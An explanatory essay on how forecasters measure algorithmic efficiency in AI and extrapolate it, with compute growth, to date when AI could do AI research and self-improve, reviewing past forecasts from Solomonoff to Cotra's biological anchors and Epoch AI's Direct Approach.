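# Extrapolating algorithmic progress to a threshold for AI self-improvement

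## What is extrapolated, and to which threshold

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given level of performance with less computing power. Researchers have tried to measure its rate, and some forecasters extrapolate that rate to estimate when AI systems will be able to do the research that produces better ones. The date matters because progress after it might depend much less on the supply of human researchers.

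In the simplest projection, a forecaster assumes that efficiency doubles each year and that AI research needs some fixed amount of computing power, then counts the doublings needed to make up the shortfall in today's largest systems. If they fall short by a factor of about 1,000, ten doublings close the gap (2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024). That takes ten years, or fewer if developers also buy more hardware. The hard part is defining efficiency and specifying exactly what happens at the threshold.

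### How researchers measure efficiency

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers over a very large set of examples. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose training a model to a fixed level of performance takes 100 units of compute in a base year. With better methods, training a new model to the same level takes 50 units a year later and 25 a year after that. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute required, so relative to the base year it has gone from 1 to 2 to 4. Its doubling time is one year, which is also the time in which the compute required halves.

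Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year. A developer that still uses 100 units of physical compute in the third year has 400 units of effective compute, because the base year's methods would have needed 400 units to match the result. If the developer has also increased its physical compute to 400 units, it has 1,600 units of effective compute.

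All of this depends on the fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) sets that level at the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and counts the operations that later networks needed to match it (44 times fewer by 2019). The paper measures savings in compute because they come in one unit, while equal gains in accuracy can differ greatly in difficulty. Going from 94.99% correct to 99.99% is a much greater feat than going from 89% to 94%.

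Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the two kinds of growth together. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold, which gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This figure represents the compute a developer would have needed to match the systems of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". Nobody ran that experiment, and they called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

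For a single innovation the matching figure is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave a recipe for it:

1. Train a model as economically as possible with compute C and record its performance.
2. Spend C again, this time with the innovation, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the plain model would have done equally well.
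4. Divide C′ by C.

If the plain model would have needed five times the compute to match the improved one, the gain is 5. Each gain applies only to the test it was measured on. One estimate is that further training on examples of people following instructions, and on human preferences between answers, was worth a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute on tests of instruction-following, but nothing on many other language tests.

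The measured gain can also depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function, f(C), such that a developer using the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with compute C. If f is constant, the gain is the same at every budget. If f rises with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and the gain might be 2 on a small run and 20 on a large one. The measured gain then rises each year because developers train larger models, even though nobody has invented anything new. A forecaster who attributes that rise to a steady stream of discoveries will wrongly expect it to continue even if the growth in hardware stops.

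### Quantities that forecasters confuse

Training efficiency determines how much it costs to make a model, and inference efficiency determines how much it costs to run one. Hernandez and Brown measured training efficiency because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about what those systems cost to operate. Both matter for self-improvement. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, distinguishes two routes: AI systems that do research can become smarter or more numerous, and cheaper inference allows the second. A fall in the price of running today's models is therefore poor evidence about when a more capable model will arrive.

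Some techniques also improve one kind of efficiency while reducing the other. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain above 26 for a method in which a second program rates 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and submits the best. The method needed almost no extra training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce, so it looks like a pure improvement only if training compute alone is counted.

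Catch-up and progress at the frontier are harder to distinguish, because the same trend line can seem to show both. Catch-up is the fall in the training compute needed to repeat something an AI system has already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates it by fitting a line through the models that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best performance achievable with a given amount of training compute. A projection to the first AI system that can do AI research concerns the frontier, since there is no earlier system to catch up with.

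The two rates can differ in either direction. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT for about 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. If the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation will yield models of the same quality for less compute, but not a better model for 10^25 FLOP. So a catch-up rate may well overstate progress at the frontier.

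Hernandez and Brown worried about the opposite error. Their measure starts when a capability first appears, so it misses whatever breakthrough made the capability practical. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, until it played Go as well as the later program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Measurements of later reductions in compute don't include that gain, and the two errors may not cancel.

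The Epoch AI post calls "algorithmic progress" probably a misnomer, because much of the measured gain may come from better training data, meaning text that developers have filtered, or generated with other models, to suit the tasks they care about. Its author finds this plausible but isn't sure the numbers add up. Software efficiency is a broader measure that counts better data and post-training (everything developers do to a model after its main training run) as well as better algorithms. The distinction matters for accounting because when a large model writes the training data for a small one, analysts usually count only the small model's compute. They leave out the effort that went into the large model and count its benefit as an efficiency gain.

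Papers also differ in what they count as effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) leaves post-training out of "effective training compute" and adds it separately. By that narrower definition, effective compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-4, released about four years later. Including post-training brings the growth closer to ten-million-fold, so two forecasters who agree on the facts could still differ tenfold on how much AI has progressed, depending on which definition they use.

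### From self-improvement to two thresholds

The reason to care about the date predates all of these measures. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at it than the humans who designed it, and could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

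Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that writers use the term inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that helps improve itself, which would cover nearly every technology in history, while others reserve it for full automation.

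The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Even if the machine can design a better one, the argument leaves open how much better the new machine is and how much work the next step takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made this the central question and called it the return on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron causes fissions that release more neutrons, and k is the average number of successors per neutron. With k below 1, the reaction levels off. The Chicago pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down. Enrico Fermi, who led the work, could calculate in advance which layer of uranium would take k past 1. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could make the same calculation for AI. He offered the pile as a simple case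 of feedback and did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

Forecasts of self-improvement involve two thresholds. The capability threshold is the level of effective compute, or of ability, at which AI could do the work of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use a strict version, in which AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. The feedback threshold is the point at which AI's contribution to research makes progress accelerate without any growth in compute or human staff. Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration.

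A small calculation shows why AI can pass the capability threshold and stay below the feedback threshold. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research effort, for example because twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Progress slows even though no human is holding it up. If each doubling requires exactly twice as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months. Progress accelerates only if the work grows more slowly than that. At one and a half times as much work per doubling, the intervals shrink from 12 months to nine and then to just under seven. Growth models formalize this condition. Bottlenecks could also slow progress. AI researchers who think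 faster still have to wait for experiments to run, and Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of chips or of good data among the things that could weaken the loop.

AI could also, in principle, set off an acceleration before it could replace human researchers, if it sped up their work enough. This is possible because the definition of the feedback threshold holds the number of human researchers constant but doesn't require it to be zero. The acceleration might not last, however. If AI helps with only one component of training, and that component already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum, the component can contribute at most one more doubling.

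Counting doublings produces a level of effective compute, so it is the right kind of calculation for the capability threshold, if there is a level at which that threshold is reached. The feedback threshold depends on how strongly research output responds to better AI, which counting doublings doesn't measure. A projection that concludes that AI will then improve itself has at best dated the capability threshold, and it assumes that the feedback threshold will also be met.

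### What the simple projection takes for granted

Even as a way of dating the capability threshold, the projection relies on four assumptions.

1. The rate is constant. It would fall if improvements became harder to find, and rise if AI began to speed up the research well before the threshold.
2. The threshold is fixed, and the forecaster knows where it is. This fails if AI research turns out to need something that effective compute does not supply, such as judgement about which experiments are worth running, or if the estimate of the required compute is simply a guess.
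3. Efficiency transfers across scales and tasks. It does not if a method that saves half the compute on small models saves a different share on large ones, or if the gains show up on the tests that researchers measure and not in the work of doing research.
4. Research inputs keep growing. If earlier doublings came from ever more staff, money and compute for experiments, then a halt in that growth would lengthen the doubling time, even with plenty of good ideas left to find.

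## The arithmetic of a steady yearly doubling

If those four assumptions hold, a forecaster can date the capability threshold with one formula. Let G be the efficiency gap, the factor by which effective compute must still grow to reach that threshold, and let T be the doubling time. After t years efficiency has doubled t/T times, so it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). The threshold arrives when that factor equals G, which gives

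t = T × log2(G).

Here log2(G) is the number of doublings in the gap. Each factor of ten is about 3.32 doublings, because 2^3.32 is about 10. At one doubling a year, gaps of 10^3, 10^6, 10^9 and 10^12 close in about 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

Papers report rates in different forms. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the doubling time in years is 1/log2(a). Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, go the other way: a doubling time of 16 months, which Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, amounts to growth of about 68% a year. For a gap of 10^6, which is just under 20 doublings, the formula gives these dates:

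| Doubling time | Growth in efficiency per year | Years to close a gap of 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years | 10-fold | 6 |
| 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 14 |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 20 |
| 16 months | 1.7-fold | 27 |
| 2.5 years | 1.3-fold | 50 |

The 8.4-month estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The fastest and slowest rows are only illustrations.

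### How errors carry through

The formula multiplies any error in the doubling time T by the number of doublings, so over 20 doublings an error of one month moves the date by 20 months. Errors in the gap G matter less, because the date depends on the logarithm of G. If the gap is ten times wider than the forecaster thought, the date moves by 3.32 doubling times, or 3.3 years at yearly doubling. At that rate, a forecaster who puts the gap between 10^5 and 10^7 gets a date 17 to 23 years away. The range is wider, 13 to 27 years, for a forecaster who is sure the gap is 10^6 but puts the doubling time between 8 and 16 months.

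Published estimates of T are less certain than that. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so 20 doublings would take about 7.5 to 24 years. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu give an interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, or about 6 to 42 years for 20 doublings. The choice of statistical model adds to the uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of their model that predicted best, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or about 2.5 to 29 years for 20 doublings. All of these ranges describe uncertainty about the average past rate, and they don't account for changes in the rate or an error in G.

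The spread is much wider when forecasters estimate the efficiency gain by a fixed date. Over ten years, a doubling time of 14.3 months yields a gain of about 300-fold, and one of 4.5 months yields about 100-million-fold. Two people whose estimates of the time to the threshold differ by a factor of three can therefore differ by a factor of about 300,000 on how efficient AI training will be in ten years.

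### Adding growth in compute

So far the calculation has left physical compute where it is. In practice developers have bought more of it every year, and Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in training runs has doubled about every six months since deep learning began, which is fourfold growth a year. Both kinds of doubling count towards effective compute. With Tc as the doubling time of physical compute, the formula becomes

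t = log2(G) / (1/T + 1/Tc).

If efficiency doubles every year and compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows eightfold a year, or three doublings. A gap of 10^6 then closes in 6.6 years, instead of the 20 it would take with efficiency gains alone. The table compares three cases, all with efficiency doubling once a year.

| Gap | Compute stays flat | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows fourfold a year for five years, then stays flat |
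|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 10^6 | 20 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 10^9 | 30 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10^12 | 40 years | 13 years | 30 years |

Each year of fourfold growth adds two doublings, which would take two years to come from efficiency alone. Five such years bring the date forward by ten years, provided the threshold isn't reached before the five years are over.

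Ho and colleagues project their rates over 2014 to 2023 and get a gain of about 22,000-fold from better methods and about a million-fold from physical compute, or 22-billion-fold together. That is 34 doublings, 20 of them from hardware. If compute had stayed fixed while methods improved at the same pace, the same gain would have taken about 21 years instead of nine. The paper calls the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, because its data include no newer model that matches an older one with even 10,000 times less compute.

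A projection that runs for decades therefore depends on an assumption about compute that the forecaster may not have noticed. Suppose someone reasons that efficiency doubles yearly, so the threshold is 30 years away. If compute also kept growing fourfold a year, effective compute would rise by a factor of 10^27 in that time. Frontier training runs took about 10^25 FLOP when Ho and colleagues wrote in 2024, so the threshold would be about 10^52 FLOP with 2024 methods. A forecaster who thinks the threshold is lower than that but still 30 years away must be assuming that compute will soon stop growing.

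That belief could be right. Fourfold yearly growth for 20 years would mean a trillion times more physical compute, so growth will have to slow eventually, and the date of the threshold depends on when it does. But if efficiency gains depend partly on growth in compute, a stall would also lengthen T, and the flat-compute column would be too optimistic.

### When the doubling time changes

To relax the constant rate, suppose that each doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If the first takes T, then n doublings take

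T × (1 + q + q^2 + … + q^(n−1)) = T × (q^n − 1)/(q − 1).

With a first doubling of one year, small departures from q = 1 add up as follows.

| Each doubling takes | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 6.1 years | 16 years | 57 years | 443 years |
| 5% longer | 5.5 years | 13 years | 33 years | 121 years |
| the same time | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
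| 5% less | 4.5 years | 8 years | 13 years | 17 years |

The four paths differ by about a year and a half over five doublings, but over 20 they range from 13 to 57 years. Slowdowns also move the date more than speedups of the same percentage. If each doubling takes 5% longer than the one before, the threshold arrives 13 years later than it would at a steady pace, while if each takes 5% less time, it arrives only seven years earlier.

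On the bottom row, the total time stays below 20 years however many doublings occur, because the doubling times shrink geometrically and their sum approaches T/(1 − q) = 1/0.05 = 20. A more extreme version goes back to 1985, when the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

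Ord (2026) retells Solomonoff's example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and shows that shrinking doubling times do not always lead to a vertical asymptote, meaning a finite date at which the curve goes to infinity. If the nth doubling takes 1/n years, the first 20 take about 3.6 years, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes every finite number, so efficiency never becomes infinite. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks explosive and is faster than any exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote either.

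Ord points out that the curve can reach infinity only if rounds of improvement, in which each AI system helps to build the next, can become arbitrarily short. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into 20 years, and the curve stays finite however large the gain from each. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, so the 20-year limit on the bottom row should not be read as a forecast. This hardly affects the date of the capability threshold, because the twentieth doubling on that path still takes about four and a half months, and the gap of 10^6 closes long before rounds would have to become impossibly short.

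Economists often assume that efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to A^p, a power of its current level. The doubling time then stays constant only if p is exactly 1, so economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case, as Ord notes. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. Doublings lengthen by 5% if p is 0.93 and shorten by 5% if p is 1.07. That small change in p accounts for the difference between 33 years and 13. Ord objects that the power law is only one possible form, and that we can't tell from a finite stretch of growth which form will hold later.

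### Paths that early data cannot separate

Steady doubling forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who has tracked efficiency for five years might draw such a line through the first and last measurements.

| Each doubling really takes | Efficiency after five years | Straight-line forecast for a gap of 10^6 | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 19 times the start | 23 years | 57 years |
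| 5% longer | 24 times | 22 years | 33 years |
| the same time | 32 times | 20 years | 20 years |
| 5% less | 49 times | 18 years | 13 years |

The forecasts fall within about five years of each other, but the true dates are 44 years apart. Examining the points in between would not help much, because even the 10% path never differs from the straight line by more than about 16%. Ten years of data help more. Over that period the shortening path departs from a straight line by more than a factor of two, but the two lengthening paths depart from it less, one by about a third and the other by about half.

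Real measurements of AI progress are noisier than that. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. The time horizon measures ability, not efficiency, but similar noise in efficiency measurements could hide a considerable departure from steady doubling.

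Estimates of T have the same problem, because they often assume a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu did so because they had too little data to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace has actually been constant. Ho and colleagues tested for a change by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year. The later rate was faster for every cutoff they tried, but only slightly, except when the cutoff was 2017. They didn't regard this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they said the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes. It could therefore miss a 5% drift per doubling.

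An S-curve is even harder to rule out. Its standard form is the logistic curve, in which a quantity y grows at the rate k × (1 − y/L) × y, where L is a ceiling and k sets the initial growth rate. While y is far below L, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is only a tenth lower than it was initially. The inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, comes at half the ceiling.

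Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and doubles every year at first, but its growth slows as it approaches a ceiling of 10,000. After five years it is 31.9, compared with 32.0 if there were no ceiling. After ten years it is 929 instead of 1,024, a 9% gap that is too small to detect given ordinary measurement error. After twenty years, efficiency would have passed 10^6 without the ceiling, but with it would still be below 10,000.

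*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data on an S-curve carry much information about its growth rate but very little about its ceiling or inflection point. If the curve were known to be logistic and the measurements were perfect, three points would determine all three quantities. If the curve might not be logistic, even perfect data may not be enough. The paper constructs a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling, so two curves with different ceilings coincide until the lower one reaches half its ceiling.

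This is as much a problem for people who expect a plateau as for those who expect none. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted too early tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Forecasters of "peak oil" repeatedly predicted an imminent decline while world production rose. A July 2020 paper predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance early on.

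The same dispute has arisen over METR's data, which METR fits with an exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and got an inflection point in June 2025, only five months before the release of the newest model in the set. This is the pattern Sandberg and colleagues warn about. The June 2025 date is also a bold claim, because a logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. A second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for trained step-by-step reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens because both components have a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would undo the plateau. They offer it as a plausible alternative and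 say that data alone can't rule out either view. New measurements from METR's test may not settle the dispute. Ord points out that its longest tasks take a person 16 hours and that METR does not trust estimates beyond that.

A separate reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reached much the same conclusion with four curves. All four fitted the data about equally well and were similar over the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

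Testing a curve on data held back from the fit is a better check than measuring how closely it fits, and Epoch AI ran this test for four measures of AI capability. Three showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight trend from 2023 onward would give, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. This suggests the rate jumped, which neither a constant T nor a fixed percentage drift describes. But capability depends on compute as well as methods, so the jump does not show that algorithmic efficiency began doubling faster.

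Knowing why a trend holds is more useful than a better fit, but forecasters often don't know why. For such cases, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which says that a process will, on average, continue for about as long as it already has. Sandberg and colleagues allow a similar rule for guessing the inflection point when the start date is known, but urge caution. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency in deep learning begin in 2012, so in 2026 Lindy's law would give the trend about 14 more years. Doubling yearly for that long would produce a gain of about 16,000-fold, well short of 10^6, while doubling every 8.4 months would fit in 20 doublings, just enough to reach it.

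## Forecasts that carried a trend to a threshold

Forecasters have extrapolated computing trends to machine intelligence since at least 1985, and we can now check which of their inputs, such as growth rates, prices and spending, were wrong. The dates they predicted are harder to judge. A forecast that machine intelligence would arrive in 2010 has failed, but one for the late 2020s can't be tested yet, and people who praise it are comparing it with other forecasts.

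### Forecasts from the price of hardware

The early forecasts included no measure of algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters extrapolated the falling price of computing to the point where a computer with the capacity of a human brain would be affordable, and mostly hoped that the programs would be ready by then.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the computing power of one brain cost ten million dollars, and that the price halved every four years. Ten thousand such machines, roughly a match for the world's computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985. Forty years of halving would cut that about a thousandfold, to 100 million dollars in 2025.

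From then on the machines would help to improve computers, and the halving time would shrink. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both set to 1 in 2025. He wrote

dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = A × c.

R is yearly spending on machines, as a fraction of the cost of matching the human community. A is (ln 2)/4, so x doubles every four years if c stays at 1, and every two years once the machines have doubled the community and c reaches 2. Spending ten million dollars a year makes R equal to 0.1, and c then goes to infinity after 11.1 years, in 2036. With ten times the spending, this happens after 4.6 years. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations break down near that point. He claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold before then.

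His rate looks too slow, but a faster one would have made the forecast worse. Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is usually given as a doubling every two years. If prices had fallen at that pace, his equations would have put the machine workforce within reach by 2005 and the infinity around 2012, and neither happened.

His calculation left out software, though he called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and allowed one to 50 years for it. In an afterthought, he added that his price for a brain might be three to ten times too low, which would mean a delay of six to 13 years at the rate he assumed. He also thought he might have overstated the number of machines needed by at least as much, which would cancel the delay.

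In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. If computing power doubles every two years, a 30-year delay corresponds to 15 doublings, or a factor of about 33,000. That would be a very large revision to an estimate of the brain's capacity, so he had probably changed his mind about more than the hardware.

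Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, each forecast AGI for the late 2020s. Kurzweil thought technical change was accelerating, so that the whole twentieth century had seen only about 25 years of progress at the pace he saw around him. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues think these forecasts and Moravec's have held up well compared with what contemporaries would have said. They may be right, but their own forecasts also fall around 2030, so the forecasters agree with each other but the prediction has not yet come true.

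Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not yet ended. He considered hardware as powerful as the brain almost a precondition. In his later *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he suggested that the forecast could fail even if the hardware arrived, because the best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. A thousandfold increase in computing power, from a million units to a billion, would then make software only 1.5 times as good.

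Yudkowsky's 1996 argument started from the moment when machines match human researchers, for which he gave no date. Because the machine researchers speed up along with their computers, the doubling times shrink in the same series as in the example that Ord retells, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. Robin Hanson (1996) quoted the argument on a mailing list and replied that computing power isn't the same as intelligence. He also asked for a more detailed argument about the doubling.

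Two years later Yudkowsky (1998) called the scenario an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible course of events. He wrote that nothing justified extending the doubling time forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. In his actual forecast, he thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific ability within five years, given a brain's worth of computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that he might need ten years with much less computing power. Nobody funded the project, so the forecast went untested. It rested on his confidence about software rather than on any extrapolation.

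In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from 2018, years ahead of their time, and doubted that chips would then improve ten times as fast. The engineers would still think at human speed, even with faster tools. The feedback in the 1996 argument is therefore weak until machines do nearly all of the research, and a forecaster who assumes it applies before then will predict too early a date.

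### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report also used the brain as a reference point, but to estimate how much compute it would take to train a system with human abilities. She then estimated when developers would have that much effective compute, which made algorithmic efficiency an explicit part of the forecast.

Nobody knew the requirement, so she made several guesses and combined them in a weighted average. These guesses are the "anchors" in the report's usual name. The most demanding anchor was all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. More moderate ones started from the computing power of a human brain and assumed different lengths of time over which the system would have to plan, from seconds to years.

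For algorithmic efficiency, Cotra began with the 16-month halving time for training compute that Hernandez and Brown had found in image recognition. An older survey of six other fields suggested between 13 and 36 months. She chose a longer halving time of two to three years because those figures came from narrow problems with clear tests that many researchers could work on directly. No one had trained a system capable of transforming the economy, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly, from improvements made for other purposes. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said she had done very little research on this input and that readers might reasonably adjust it in either direction.

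The median was near 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own estimate to about 2040. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that most of the forecast's error came from assuming slow growth in efficiency. Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Later data from Epoch AI showed growth of 10.7-fold, with efficiency tripling each year instead of rising by about 30%. Alexander attributes the gap in efficiency growth to AlexNet-level image recognition having become an easy task with few efficiency gains left to find, while the frontier still had many, which would mean Cotra adjusted the rate in the wrong direction.

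His claim can be checked roughly. He estimates that the threshold was about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or 40 doublings, away in 2020. Efficiency that doubles every two and a half years supplies 12 of those doublings by 2050, so physical compute must supply the other 28. The table shows when the threshold would be reached if efficiency grew faster, under two schedules for compute. In the first, the 28 doublings are spread evenly over the 30 years. In the second, compute grows 2.8-fold a year, which is the 3.6-fold growth with efficiency gains removed, and it stops growing after 19 years.

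| Efficiency doubles every | Compute grows evenly | Compute grows fast, then stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2050 | 2050 |
| 1 year | 2041 | 2036 |
| 7.6 months (tripling each year) | 2036 | 2033 |

If efficiency doubles every year, the forecast date moves nine to 14 years earlier. The effect is larger when compute growth stops early, because the last decade of the original forecast then depends on efficiency gains alone. If compute also grows at the higher measured rate, the gap closes in about 2032. Cotra used a range of thresholds, so no single calculation reproduces her forecast, but the efficiency rate is enough to account for an error of more than a decade.

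The anchors mattered less than critics expected. Alexander thinks all the planning lengths she considered were probably wrong by a factor of ten or more. But with 3.6-fold growth a year, a factor of ten shifts the forecast by less than two years. The highest and lowest anchors also roughly offset each other.

The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that Cotra entered quantities such as efficiency growth as single values when they should have been ranges. With a range for the rate, the 2030s would have looked much more plausible. One reader of Alexander's essay suggested that a forecaster who started with the right rate might have found the resulting date implausible and adjusted something else. Recalculating the forecast can't rule out that possibility. Because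 AGI hasn't arrived, Alexander is measuring Cotra's error against current opinion, which could also be wrong.

### Faster rates and other thresholds

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post from 2020, used the same 16-month figure as Cotra. It forecast that algorithms would become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient by 2030. The upper figure corresponds to one doubling a year. It also forecast that the budgets of the largest training runs would grow between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, to between $1 billion and $10 billion, and that hardware would improve by a factor of eight to 13. Multiplying these factors gave an increase in effective compute of between 800,000-fold and 130-million-fold.

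The author took the threshold from an admittedly rough estimate that GPT-3, then the leading language model, would need 2.2 million times more compute to predict text as well as a person. Some people thought that predicting text this well would amount to human-level language ability, and perhaps to general intelligence.

One commenter objected that once somebody has solved a problem, finding more efficient ways to solve it again is easy and is weak evidence about unsolved problems. The author partly agreed and later added a note expressing less confidence about algorithmic progress. But on Alexander's figures, the forecast had underestimated that progress. Efficiency that triples each year rises about 59,000-fold in a decade, far above the forecast's upper limit. Effective compute that grows 10.7-fold a year passes the 2.2-million-fold mark after a little over six years, in 2026. AI systems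 still don't do everything that human researchers do, so on those figures either the growth estimate and the threshold were both too low, or predicting text was the wrong thing to measure.

In its Direct Approach of 2023, Epoch AI set a different threshold, the point at which a language model's scientific writing could pass for an expert's over the length of a research paper. Language models' prediction errors shrink in a regular way as compute grows, and the smaller the errors, the more text a judge has to read to tell the model's writing from an expert's. Epoch could therefore estimate how much compute a model would need to write convincingly at a given length.

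The compute threshold is extremely sensitive to the length of text chosen. In the formula Epoch used, the avoidable part of the prediction error falls with about the 0.15 power of compute, so the compute required rises with about the 6.5th power of the length. Requiring ten times as much convincing text therefore raises the threshold about three-million-fold. Epoch's staff chose the length by polling one another, and their 80% range ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments), which spans about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. They also guessed how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, with a median of 53 times as much. Because the method gives an upper limit, Epoch then shifted the whole distribution downwards.

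The rate of efficiency growth was better grounded. Epoch took 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold annual growth, from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image recognition. It multiplied this rate by an uncertain factor to account for the move from images to more general systems, and slowed growth as efficiency approached a ceiling, typically about five orders of magnitude above the 2023 level. Spending on training also grew, up to a maximum share of the world economy.

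The result was a median of 2029 for AI that would transform the economy, with a 10% chance of it arriving before 2025 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2084. Epoch AI presented this as what the trends imply, not as its staff's overall opinion. In the first few months, it replaced its estimates of efficiency growth and spending growth, and fixed a bug that had occasionally produced absurdly low thresholds. The forecast has had no real test, because 2029 hasn't arrived yet. The threshold contributes far more uncertainty than any plausible disagreement about the rate of efficiency growth, since at 2.5-fold a year, efficiency alone would take 16 years to make up for one tenfold change in the length of text.

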